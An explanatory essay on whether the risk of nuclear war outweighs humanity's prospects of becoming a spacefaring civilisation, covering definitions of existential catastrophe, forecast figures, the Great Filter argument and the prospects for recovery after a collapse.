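# Nuclear war and humanity's chance of becoming a spacefaring civilisation

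## What the two outcomes are and how their chances can be compared

Nuclear weapons get their energy from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, and one warhead can destroy a city. The United States dropped two on Japan in August 1945, and no state has used one in war since. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) puts the world's stockpile at more than 70,000 warheads at its peak in the 1980s and about 12,500 in 2023, when nearly nine in ten were American or Russian. A war that used a large share of today's warheads could kill billions of people, mostly through hunger if smoke from burning cities dimmed the sun and harvests failed. Scientists disagree about how severe that effect would be.

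In the same decades, a Soviet pilot orbited the Earth (1961) and twelve Americans walked on the Moon (1969 to 1972). Nothing in known physics forbids people from living permanently elsewhere in the solar system or from travelling, very slowly, to other stars. Ord (2020) argues in *The Precipice* that the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, while a humanity that spread beyond it could have trillions.

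People have had the means to wreck their civilisation since the middle of the twentieth century but cannot yet settle beyond Earth, so a nuclear war may come before they can. Some people therefore argue that the prospect of nuclear war outweighs the prospect of expansion into space, however feasible the engineering. Opponents answer that survivors of even a very large nuclear war could rebuild, and that the danger may shrink with time. Both sides switch between several meanings of "nuclear war", "spacefaring" and "outweighs", and some of their disagreement disappears once these terms are defined.

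### Four nuclear outcomes

The least severe of the four is a single nuclear detonation in war. It might kill more than a hundred thousand people if it hit a city, or almost nobody if a state fired it over empty sea as a warning. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, thinks any assessment of the larger danger should include even small uses, because they make larger wars more likely.

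A nuclear catastrophe is an event in which nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people. The threshold comes from *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts). Ten million deaths in so short a time would be an unprecedented horror, but they would not end industrial society. Industrial society survived the Second World War, which killed about 80 million people.

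Collapse means the loss of industrial civilisation across most of the world, with survivors. A collapse counts as an existential catastrophe, the gravest outcome, only if the survivors never regain roughly today's technology.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) gave the standard definition of an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He contrasted such risks with "endurable" ones, from which humanity could eventually recover, and counted a worldwide dark age as endurable provided that it passed. Ord defines existential risks as those "that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". These include extinction, a collapse from which nobody ever recovers, and a permanent tyranny over the whole world. Ord leaves out "new dark ages", terrible as they would be.

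Neither definition specifies how sure one must be that a loss is permanent. After a collapse there would nearly always be some chance of recovery, so one could argue that humanity's potential had survived. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, deals with this by measuring loss in expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An existential catastrophe is then, roughly, an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. If survivors of a collapse have a probability q of recovering fully, and almost nothing of the former prospects remains without recovery, the collapse removes a fraction of about 1 − q of the expected value. Greaves suggests that "a large fraction" might mean 90%, though she would also accept 50%. A collapse would therefore be existential only if the chance of recovery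 were below 10% under the first threshold, or below 50% under the second.

Some apparent disputes about nuclear war are really about these definitions. Scouras holds that nuclear war is plainly not an existential risk, because he sees "no credible scenario in which humans do not survive to repopulate the earth". He means extinction, and grants that a war might set civilisation back centuries. Bostrom thinks a limited exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, would not be existential, but he counts all-out war as an existential risk, partly because the survivors might never recover. A reader could accept Scouras's claim about survival and still share Bostrom's worry about recovery.

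Forecasts show how much the choice of outcome matters. In 2022 a research group ran a forecasting contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* gives the median answers, including these for the years up to the end of 2030:

| Outcome by the end of 2030 | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts |
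|---|---|---|
| One use of a nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people | 4% | 4.5% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity within five years | 0.5% | 1% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.001% | 0.02% |

Among superforecasters, the top figure is 4,000 times the bottom one. Among experts it is 225 times, though only four nuclear experts answered the question about a single weapon and thirteen answered the others. The middle row's threshold, a tenth of humanity, is roughly 800 million people, eighty times the 10 million in the survey by Williams and colleagues. None of the three questions is about collapse, which is a limitation because much of the argument about space depends on what follows a collapse.

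### Three meanings of "spacefaring"

Humanity is already spacefaring in the loosest sense. Governments and companies send crews into orbit, and people have lived aboard space stations for decades. Those crews depend on Earth for food, spare parts and most other necessities. If launches stopped, they would have to come home or die, so crewed flight of this kind protects nobody from a war on Earth.

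A self-sustaining settlement is a community off the Earth that would survive indefinitely if all supplies from Earth stopped. Its size and distance from Earth matter much less. A town of 50,000 people on Mars that had to import its microchips and medicines would not qualify, because a nuclear war that ended the shipments would eventually kill its residents too. In this argument, a spacefaring civilisation is one that has self-sustaining settlements beyond the Earth. The reason for this definition comes from Greaves, who argues that if the Earth became uninhabitable while people lived equally good lives on other planets, no existential catastrophe would have occurred, because where people live has no moral importance in itself.

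Expanding to other stars is a much larger undertaking. The nearest other star is more than four light years away, and any spacecraft yet built would take at least tens of thousands of years to reach it. Ord's trillions of years depend on this expansion, since the Sun will not last that long. A civilisation that never left the solar system could still count as spacefaring.

### Feasible and probable

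Expansion is feasible if the laws of nature and the available resources permit it. That is a fact about what people could do, and it tells us little about what they will do. For humanity to become spacefaring, people must survive with their technology until they are able to found self-sustaining settlements. They must then choose to pay for them and go. And the settlements must last. The chance of the whole is the product of the chances of the parts, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones have gone well:

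P(spacefaring) = P(survive until able) × P(go, if able) × P(settlements last, if people go)

If the three stages had chances of success of 80%, 50% and 50%, the overall chance would be 20%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how a project can be feasible, with every stage at least as likely as not to succeed, and still probably fail.

Whether humanity becomes spacefaring depends partly on choice. Nobody returned to the Moon's surface for more than fifty years after the last Apollo landing in 1972, though no physical law prevented it. Bostrom describes how progress could stop for longer, either because a stable world government halts technological change or because technical hurdles prove too high. Nuclear war most directly affects survival, but it could also affect the other conditions by leaving people too poor to go into space or by spreading to the settlements there.

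### How a yearly risk adds up

The survival condition runs over time, so it needs a rate. Yearly risk is the probability that an event happens in a given year, provided it has not happened before. If the yearly risk is r, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − r. The chance of getting through two is (1 − r) × (1 − r), because the second year matters only if the first went well. Over T years the chance is

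(1 − r)^T

At 1% a year, the chance of a century without the event is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The chance that it happens within the century is therefore about 63%, not the 100% you would get by adding up the yearly chances. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* makes the same point with a traveller who takes a hundred flights, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a long delay.

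The formula can also turn a chance over several years into a yearly chance, which lets one compare forecasts over different periods. In a 2005 survey by the office of the US senator Richard Lugar, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, which Williams and colleagues convert to 2.2% a year.

If r is the yearly risk of nuclear war, the formula gives the chance of avoiding war, and humanity's chance of survival may be far higher. For example, if the yearly risk of war is 1% and one such war in a hundred would be an existential catastrophe, the yearly risk of existential catastrophe is 0.01%. Humanity would then have a 37% chance of getting through the century without a nuclear war and a 99% chance of getting through it without an existential catastrophe.

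The formula also assumes that r stays the same. Scouras observes that even a very low yearly likelihood leads to near certainty over enough years, provided it does not decrease. If the risk starts at 1% and falls each year by a fiftieth of its current value, the chance that the event never happens is about 61%. The conclusion that disaster is only a matter of time therefore depends on a forecast about politics.

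Being unsure of the yearly risk makes a century without nuclear war more likely than being sure of the average risk would. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, which averages 1%. The chance of a century without nuclear war is 90% at the low rate and 15% at the high rate, or about 53% overall. If the risk were known to be 1%, the chance would be only 37%. The difference arises because the years are not independent when the rate is unknown, since each year without war is some evidence that the rate is low. *Cumulative probabilities for nuclear war* (2022), a blog post presenting a chart by Max Roser, raises a similar concern about independence and warns against treating such figures as highly exact. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* converts a risk of 0.25–2.5% a year into 20–80% for the century. Such conversions help show the stakes, but they are only rough estimates.

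### Two readings of "outweighs"

The claim that nuclear danger outweighs humanity's prospects in space can mean two things. The comparative claim is that a nuclear existential catastrophe is more likely than humanity ever becoming spacefaring. The causal claim is that nuclear risk makes a spacefaring future much less likely than it would otherwise be. Either claim can be true without the other.

Let n be the chance that a nuclear existential catastrophe happens before humanity becomes spacefaring, and let s be the chance that humanity becomes spacefaring if no such catastrophe happens first. The overall chance of becoming spacefaring is (1 − n) × s. If n is 40% and s is 80%, the overall chance is 48%. The comparative claim, that the catastrophe is more likely than becoming spacefaring, is then false, because 48% is more than 40%. The causal claim, that nuclear risk lowers the chance of becoming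 spacefaring, is still true, because the risk cuts that chance from 80% to 48%.

The reverse can also happen. If n is 2% and s is only 1%, nuclear catastrophe is about twice as likely as a spacefaring future, yet removing the nuclear danger would raise the chance of that future only from 0.98% to 1%. In this case, something other than nuclear weapons keeps people on Earth. Nuclear catastrophe is more likely than a spacefaring future whenever n is greater than s/(1 + s), so a person can believe that it is more likely because they doubt humanity will settle space, even if they don't think nuclear war is especially likely.

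The two probabilities do not add up to one in either example. With n at 40% and the spacefaring future at 48%, the remaining 12% covers worlds where people avoid nuclear ruin but never settle space. They might die out from another cause, or live contentedly on the Earth for millions of years. One could close this gap by defining a failure to settle space as an existential catastrophe in its own right. Greaves gives a reason not to, which is that an existential catastrophe is naturally an event, and never doing something is not. She allows that an event that made settlement much less likely could still qualify, so a nuclear war might count as an existential catastrophe partly because it reduced humanity's chance of settling space.

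According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, Ord puts the chance that nuclear war and the famine after it end humanity within the next century at one in a thousand. If that is right, the comparative claim holds for this century only if the chance of a self-sustaining settlement by its end is also about one in a thousand or lower. The direct reduction in humanity's chance of becoming spacefaring is equally small. The causal claim could still be true because of wars that don't end humanity. A war that killed a billion people and left the rest poor for two centuries would add nothing to n, but it could lower s by keeping humanity on one planet for longer, exposed to other dangers.

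## The argument that nuclear war will probably come before expansion into space

People who expect nuclear war to come first see a race between founding a self-sustaining settlement in space and fighting a nuclear war that ends the effort for good. Either event has to happen only once. Such a war could begin this year, while the settlement is probably at least decades away and may be centuries away.

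### The premises and their weight

In *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) pointed out that, in the Earth's 4.5 billion years, a species first became able to wipe itself out and first became able to reach other worlds within the same few centuries. Both abilities came from the same technology. Wernher von Braun built the V-2, the first rocket able to reach the edge of space, as a weapon for Nazi Germany. Soviet engineers designed a rocket to carry a nuclear warhead, then used it to launch the first satellite in 1957. If technology generally develops this way, by the time a civilisation can leave its planet, it can also ruin it. The power to destroy has also grown much faster than the power to settle elsewhere.

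The danger also recurs every year, so even small risks build up. In *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication*, the German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner (1973) applied this reasoning to an arms race. He assumed that weapons go out of date every seven years or so, and that the balance between the two sides may become unstable each time they are replaced. If each replacement carries a 10% chance of war, war becomes more likely than not after 46 years. His 10% was only an illustration, and comes to about 1.5% a year. At that rate, there would be a 45% chance of avoiding nuclear war for the 53 years since then, so its absence does not refute his figure. False alarms, past crises and expert forecasts provide a better basis for estimating the risk.

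Settling space takes a long time. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) thought that a rich enough society could nearly build slow, self-sufficient starships already, and that tiny self-copying probes might be possible within a few centuries. Sagan expected that people could set up bases on Mars within a human lifetime, without even doubling the budgets of the spacefaring nations. Such bases would still depend on shipments, so the argument turns on how long a self-sustaining settlement would take. The evidence comes from engineering and from the size of the economy that a modern settlement would require.

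The remaining premise is that a large nuclear war would end the effort or cripple it permanently. Suppose that a self-sustaining settlement is 200 years away and that the risk of a large nuclear war is 1% a year until then. If every such war permanently prevented settlement, humanity would have a 13% chance of building one. The chance would be 82% if one war in ten did so, and 98% if one in a hundred did.

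The argument depends most on the premise that a nuclear war would permanently prevent expansion into space. The chance of this happening is roughly the yearly risk of war multiplied by the share of wars that would be final and by the number of years before expansion. The range that 80,000 Hours gives for the yearly risk spans only a factor of ten. Opinions about the share of wars that would be final vary more, from practically zero, which is close to Scouras's view if only extinction counts, to a substantial fraction. Studies of smoke, famine and recovery after collapse therefore matter more to the argument than counts of near misses.

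### From alien civilisations to the time of perils

Astronomers came to this argument after they began to ask, around 1960, whether radio telescopes could pick up signals from other civilisations. The answer depends on how long such civilisations last, and von Hoerner proposed a few thousand years in a 1961 article in *Science*. According to *Time*, he thought that scientific warfare had surely brought destruction in many cases. Some civilisations would have wiped themselves out completely. Others would have killed only the higher forms of life, and new civilisations would later have evolved from the survivors. He thought that humanity was approaching its first great crisis and that its best hope was to listen for advice from an older civilisation that had survived several.

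The Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii and Sagan discussed the same question in *Intelligent Life in the Universe* (1966). They allowed that some civilisations might destroy themselves soon after acquiring the means to do so, while those that survived that period might last for a very long time.

By 1973 von Hoerner did not think war was the most likely reason for the absence of visible aliens. He listed self-destruction as one of four crises, along with population explosion, genetic degeneration and stagnation. He suspected that civilisations which survived such crises had made themselves so stable and sober that they no longer wanted any great enterprise and had turned to other interests. If he was right, the danger of war could stop a civilisation from expanding into space even if it avoided the war.

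In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Sagan (1983) explained why it matters so much whether a nuclear war causes human extinction. If the population stayed constant and humanity lasted ten million years, which he took as typical for a successful species, some 500 trillion people were yet to come. By that count, extinction would be a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions. Sagan was estimating the stakes, not the likelihood, and he did not count people living in space, so expansion would make the loss even larger.

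In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan brought these ideas together by imagining many worlds on which science gives a civilisation immense powers almost at once. Some civilisations limit what people may do and pass safely through "the time of perils", while others perish. The survivors must eventually take to space, because asteroid and comet impacts endanger every planet in the long run. Self-sufficient communities on many worlds would protect the species from catastrophe. The philosopher David Thorstad, among others, doubts that settlement would make people so much safer.

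Sagan also considered an argument by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott that requires no knowledge of weapons. If the present is not a special moment in human history, humanity is probably neither near its beginning nor near its end. From this Gott estimated that humanity has between 12 years and 8 million years left, with a 1-in-40 chance of lasting less than 12 years. Sagan replied that the present is special, because people have only now become able to destroy themselves or escape to other worlds. He judged the short-term prospects worse than Gott's figures and the long-term prospects better. He admitted that he could not predict whether the new weapons would hasten extinction more than spaceflight would delay it, and he did not go as far as claiming that nuclear war would probably come first.

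### The silence of the sky

The argument so far rests on a single case, humanity. Hanson looked for evidence in the fate of other civilisations. He argued that life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, and that a few willing colonists are enough to fill a new one, even if most of their kind prefer to stay at home. Within a million years, some descendants of a civilisation like ours could be spreading outwards at close to the speed of light. They would alter what they reached, for example by surrounding stars with solar collectors, and astronomers could see the results.

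Astronomers see no sign of civilisations expanding through space, an absence known as the Great Silence. Ordinary physics explains the planets, the nearby stars and other galaxies very well without any purposeful activity. Hanson concluded that, among the billion trillion stars whose past we can observe, no lifeless matter has ever given rise to a civilisation that spread visibly through space. He listed nine stages, from a suitable star system through simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction and tool-using animals to the present day and finally a "colonization explosion". At least one step must be extremely improbable, and he called the whole obstacle the Great Filter.

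If the filter's improbable step was the origin of life, humanity is already past it. Hanson wrote that "we should fear for our future" if the step instead comes between the present and expansion into space, and he named nuclear war and ecological collapse as scenarios to take especially seriously. In an online message two years earlier, Hanson (1996) estimated that humanity would have only about one chance in 10^20 of starting a wave of colonisation if the filter lay ahead.

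In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) hopes that the search for alien life finds nothing. He would welcome a sterile Mars, because life that had arisen twice in one solar system would probably be common, and the filter would then be more likely to lie ahead of us. A summary of the article in The Wilson Quarterly (2008) includes nuclear destruction among the possible filters to come. But *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) quotes Bostrom's two demanding conditions for a technological filter: virtually all sufficiently advanced civilisations must discover the technology, and the discovery must almost always lead to existential disaster.

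Nuclear weapons may well meet the condition about discovery, since atomic nuclei behave the same way everywhere. They seem less likely to meet the condition about disaster. Centauri Dreams' *The ‘Great Filter’ Tackles Fermi* (2008) reports Bostrom's point that a setback of a thousand years, like the one that followed the fall of Rome, is short for a civilisation that might last millions. A war that people recover from therefore cannot be the filter. A steady risk of a war with no recovery would have to last far longer than the 81 years humanity has lived with nuclear weapons. At 1% a year, it would take about 4,600 years to reduce the survivors to one civilisation in 10^20, and the filter would fail if any large group of civilisations ended the danger sooner.

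The astronomer Brian Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, describes how a nuclear standoff might be deadlier than the Cold War suggests. Humanity's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because only survivors can look back on such a standoff. In several incidents a few individuals prevented a global war, and Lacki suggests that their decisions may have been flukes and that the war may have happened in almost every other history. He adds that civilisations could face many crises instead of one. A civilisation that faced 70 independent crises, with an even chance of surviving each, would have less than one chance in 10^21 of surviving them all.

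### An inference from humanity's own existence

Olson, a physicist, and Ord turned the worry into a calculation that does not depend on searching the sky. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, write q for the chance that a civilisation at humanity's present stage goes on to expand between galaxies. It might fail to do so because it died out or because it chose to stay at home. They write v for the speed of expansion and γ for the rate at which civilisations like ours arise. When any of these is larger, expanding civilisations have filled more of the universe by now. The share of space that is still empty is

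e^(−γqv³s)

where s is a number that depends on the history of the universe.

They then apply a rule, the Self-Indication Assumption, which holds that you should reason as though you were a random pick from all the observers who might exist. In practice, each hypothesis gains weight in proportion to the number of observers it contains who would see what you see. Humans see a young civilisation, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, in a region that nobody has taken over. The number of civilisations in that position is proportional to the rate at which they arise multiplied by the empty share of space:

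γ × e^(−γqv³s)

Nobody knows γ even roughly, so Olson and Ord treat every order of magnitude as equally likely, which gives each value a weight proportional to 1/γ. Summing over γ then leaves 1/(qv³s). Updating any prior on q therefore means dividing the weight on each value by that value, then rescaling the weights to add up to one. Low values of q gain weight because a universe in which few civilisations expand has room for many more like ours.

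The adjustment can have a large effect. If you initially think q is equally likely to be 50% or 1%, then after the adjustment you should be 98% sure that it is 1%, and your overall estimate of humanity's chance of expanding into space falls from about 25% to about 2%.

To see what this means for particular dangers, Olson and Ord split q into independent factors, one for each challenge that every civilisation must get through:

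q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The same adjustment applies separately to the chance of surviving until the technology exists (q₁) and the chance of expanding after that (q₂), so you should become more pessimistic about both. You therefore cannot attribute the whole adjustment to a harmless preference for staying at home. Olson and Ord conclude that every independent, universal source of existential risk is more likely than it seemed.

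The size of the adjustment depends on what you already believed. One factor is humanity's chance of escaping permanent ruin by nuclear war. If you think this chance is equally likely to be 99% or 50%, the adjustment lowers your estimate of it from 74.5% to about 66%. If you were already sure it was between 99% and 100%, your estimate barely changes. The calculation magnifies doubts people already have about escaping such ruin, without adding new reasons for doubt.

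The argument also depends on a disputed rule, the Self-Indication Assumption. Lacki objects that this rule gives almost no weight to the universe being small, so no actual evidence could persuade someone who uses it that the universe is small. Olson and Ord accept that there are reasons for scepticism and offer a test. The same reasoning makes slow expansion much more likely than fast expansion, so someone who thought top speeds of 10% and 90% of the speed of light equally likely should become 99.9% sure of the lower one. If engineers find that very fast spacecraft are practical, both this prediction and the extra pessimism about survival fail. A search that found no expanding civilisations would not change the estimate of q. Only humanity's own successful expansion would restore the original estimate, and that would come too late to be useful as a warning.

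### Other explanations and other filters

Lacki also gives the main reasons to doubt that the nuclear filter is universal. The Cold War standoff may not have been inevitable even in human history, let alone on other planets. Crises may share causes, such as scarcity, so a society that solves one may be better able to solve the next. People can foresee dangers and plan for them, and societies can withstand shocks.

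The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in an EA Forum article on the Great Filter, has a good answer to the point about foresight. If nearly all civilisations fail, many of them presumably also saw the danger and made plans, so having a plan is little comfort. But this answer works only if the filter lies ahead of humanity.

The lack of any sign of aliens may not be evidence that civilisations tend to destroy themselves before expanding into space. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that an empty sky is not very surprising given how uncertain each step from lifeless matter to civilisation is. Because the probabilities of these steps multiply, a single extremely improbable step is enough to leave humanity alone. Lacki reaches a similar position by a different method, estimating an 18% chance that aliens exist anywhere in the observable universe, with a range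 from 1.4% to 47% under different assumptions. If no other civilisation ever arose, the silence is no evidence about nuclear war, though the warheads on Earth would be just as dangerous.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) challenges the idea that intelligence required a series of very improbable steps, and treats this as an argument against the Great Filter. But if the past steps were easy, Hanson's reasoning implies that the filter is more likely to lie ahead of us, unless he is wrong to assume that some civilisation would have expanded visibly. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman, 2020) gives grounds for doubting that assumption. It lists technological, economic and political obstacles to settling a galaxy, and cites models in which settlers spread widely but leave some planets, including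 the Earth, untouched.

People who accept a late filter disagree about what it is. The 2017 paper on biotechnology supposes that a million people could each end their civilisation, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in any year. Half of all civilisations would be gone within about 700 years, and only one in 10^24 would last 56,000 years. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) discusses a proposal that artificial intelligence ends civilisations before they can settle several planets. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, suggests that the filter is depopulation. He projects that births will settle at about 1.35 per woman, below the 2.1 that keep a population steady, which would leave 10 million people by 2549 and about 10,000 by 3002. The forecast requires birth rates to stay low for a thousand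 years, through enormous social change.

The favoured filter seems to follow the worries of the day, even though the sky has looked equally silent throughout. In 1973 von Hoerner ranked population growth beside nuclear war and warned that the curve that best fitted the past 2,000 years of population reached infinity in 2026. Dougan, writing in 2026, worried about too few births. Bertolami (2025), in *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology*, remarks that climate risks have replaced nuclear war in such discussions, though the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East may bring it back.

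### What the silence can reveal about nuclear war

Better observations could make a late filter more or less plausible. Haqq-Misra and colleagues imagine a telescope that examines about 60 potentially habitable planets and finds signs of life on all of them but signs of technology on none. That result would imply, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of planets with life have detectable technology. The filter would then be more likely to lie in humanity's recent evolutionary past or in its near future.

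Even this result would not single out nuclear war, because it would raise suspicion of every late danger and every reason for staying at home. Models do not solve the problem. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) simulated the Milky Way in *A Statistical Estimation of the Occurrence of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* and found that the number of civilisations depended most on the probability that complex life destroys itself, but they had to assume that probability. Universe Today's *how long do civilisations last* reports a study that infers from the silence that civilisations typically last at most about 5,000 years. The inference holds only if intelligent life is common, and nuclear war is one of seven threats the study lists.

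Direct evidence would have to come from the remains of civilisations that destroyed themselves. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (2015) suggests looking for such remains, because it is extremely hard to choose between explanations when we know of only one civilisation. Until someone finds them, estimates of the nuclear danger have to rely on evidence from Earth.

Hanson's argument from the silence also concerns civilisations that rebuild stars and galaxies, which is a much larger achievement than becoming spacefaring. He grants that small colonies in our own asteroid belt could be hard to detect. Humanity could found self-sustaining settlements on Mars and dozens of moons without changing anything a distant astronomer would notice. Many civilisations may have got that far and no further, so even a severe filter ahead could leave humanity a good chance of becoming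 spacefaring within the solar system.

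## The argument that nuclear war would delay expansion rather than prevent it

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was far greater. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so if a few people survive, nearly all of human history could still lie ahead.

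The comparison depends on the remaining 1% being able to rebuild. If they can, even a war that kills billions only delays expansion into space. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe The Future* and its *End Notes* (2022), uses 500 million years as a cautious estimate of how long people could live on Earth. A delay of 5,000 years would take up 0.001% of that time. Natural hazards would probably not wipe out the survivors during the delay. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) infer from the long survival of the genus *Homo* that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is probably below one in 870,000, or about 0.6% over 5,000 years.

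In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor (2018) estimated that large nuclear or biological catastrophes are about 80–90% likely to delay space colonisation rather than prevent it. He worried mainly that an extreme catastrophe might kill everyone outright, and less that survivors would fail to recover. A reader objected that he seemed too certain, and that he treated population as the only bottleneck, as if technology would follow by itself. Gloor replied that he was mostly deferring to people who had thought about recovery at length, and that he knew less about this than about anything else in his essay. He also argued that survivors would inherit domesticated crops and animals and already-mined metals, and that slow growth over a long time could replace the rapid growth that fossil fuels allowed. He added that if extinction is very unlikely, people would get several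 attempts at recovery.

Gloor's figure is therefore only as reliable as the research on recovery. Anyone who thinks a collapse would be permanent also has to explain why the survivors could never reorganise and rebuild, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out.

### Enough people to start again

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Rodriguez (2020) judged extinction within about a generation exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity died but buildings and the climate were unharmed. She thought it very unlikely if 90% died and a nuclear winter followed, and fairly unlikely if 99.99% died, leaving 800,000 people. She thought extinction would become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

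The biological minimum is much lower. Rodriguez puts it at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes, and a figure of 300 comes up in her interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021). The 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

Survivors would at first live on what remained in shops, warehouses and grain stores, which Rodriguez expects to last some of them one to ten years. They would have to learn to farm, fish or hunt before the supplies ran out, and they might fail. More than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition, though fit and well supplied, died slowly in the Arctic because they did not know the hunting techniques that kept the local Inuit alive. But many survivors would already know how to feed themselves where they lived. MacAskill reports that about 2 billion people in developing countries live on farms smaller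 than two hectares. Rodriguez calculates that even if half of humanity died and only a tenth of the remaining subsistence farmers could carry on, more than 50 million people would still have the necessary skills and land.

Rodriguez also explains why so many separate groups would have to die out for humanity to go extinct. Suppose 8 million people survive in isolated groups, each with a 99% chance of dying out. If there are 800 groups of 10,000 people, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about one in 3,000. The chance rises to 45% with 80 groups of 100,000 and 92% with eight groups of a million, though Rodriguez finds it implausible that a million people would have only a 1% chance of leaving any descendants.

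The calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent. A drought might destroy one group and spare the rest, but a nuclear winter would cut harvests in many places at once. Rodriguez accepts that such links would raise the risk, but replies that no catastrophe is likely to affect the whole world equally, and that farming might still be possible in parts of the Southern Hemisphere when it was not in the north.

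Some countries might avoid collapse. According to Million Year View's summary of *The Precipice*, Ord thinks New Zealand and south-eastern Australia could survive with most of their technology and institutions intact, since they are unlikely targets and the surrounding ocean would reduce the cooling. Australia produces about six times the calories its people eat, and New Zealand about four times. Both countries import much of their machinery, medicine and electronics, so their industries would shrink without trade. But even a damaged industrial country would be a far better starting point for recovery than scattered bands of farmers.

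*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines whether the United States could feed itself if nobody could grow crops outdoors, raise new livestock or hunt wild land animals. It concludes that factories could probably begin making enough food by other means before stocks ran out. This is encouraging for an industrial country that the war spared, but less so for the United States, because the calculation assumes today's factories and supply chains, many of which a nuclear war would destroy.

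### Seeds, books, metal and fuel

If 99% of people died, about 80 million would remain. MacAskill estimates that the world last had so few people around 2500 BC, when several civilisations already existed. He also reports a warning from the researcher Matthew van der Merwe that a population that starts small is different from one that suddenly becomes small, much as 20 kilograms is a healthy weight for a six-year-old but a fatal one for an adult.

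Recovery time would depend on the population's growth rate. At 1% a year, 80 million people would become 8 billion in about 460 years. At 0.04% a year, the average between 10,000 BC and AD 1700, it would take about 11,500 years. *Population After a Catastrophe* uses three models of population growth and finds a full recovery unlikely, which would make expansion to the stars less likely too. Smaller populations have fewer inventors and smaller markets, although modern industry may need far fewer than 8 billion people.

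Farming should return quickly wherever the climate allows it. People in several parts of the world developed agriculture independently after the last ice age, and survivors of a nuclear war would have crops that farmers had spent thousands of years improving. Many modern hybrids do not breed true, so survivors would need older varieties, which seed banks hold. Rodriguez later published an early draft on whether civilisation would recover, warning that parts of it were probably wrong. In it, she argues that crop rotation, basic fertilisers and simple machinery would let one farm worker feed five other people. Those five could then do other work, which the later stages of recovery require.

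Books are the survivors' greatest advantage over their ancestors. MacAskill counts at least 230,000 libraries in the few countries that have no defence alliance with a nuclear power. Rodriguez counts about 80,000 in countries that are unlikely to be involved in a nuclear war and have very dry regions, where paper could last for centuries. The survivors' descendants could learn germ theory and basic chemistry from these books instead of rediscovering them.

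Many practical skills are hard to learn from books, however, and small populations can lose them. After rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, its people gradually gave up complex tools, and bone tools had vanished by about 3,500 years ago. Europeans stopped making Roman-style concrete for more than a thousand years, although the Pantheon still stood in Rome. The Tasmanians had no books and medieval Europeans had few that explained concrete, so neither case closely matches the aftermath of a nuclear war, but both are evidence against assuming that people can relearn a technology from its remains.

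Some metals may be easier to obtain after a collapse than before industrialisation, because people have already refined them and survivors would only have to melt down what they found in the ruins (Jehn 2024, *How long until recovery after collapse?*). A society that took many centuries to recover would find less to salvage, since modern reinforced concrete begins to degrade after about twenty years, much sooner than Roman concrete.

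Energy is a harder problem, because easily reached coal is running out. A Happier World, a video channel that summarised MacAskill's chapter on collapse, expects 80 million people to have great difficulty industrialising without it. Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* is a guide to rebuilding civilisation, calls an industrial revolution without coal "at a minimum, very difficult". MacAskill is more optimistic, and in a quick estimate puts the chance of recovery at 95% with accessible coal and 90% without it.

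Survivors could burn charcoal, which burns hotter than coal and comes from trees that grow back, or generate electricity from wind and water, but they would struggle to get enough energy this way. Rodriguez cites a traditional windmill that produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year after researchers fitted it with a generator. An average European uses about 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year, so such a windmill would supply one person with a modern standard of living. These sources could support workshops and some heavy industry, but growth would probably be much slower than in Britain after 1750.

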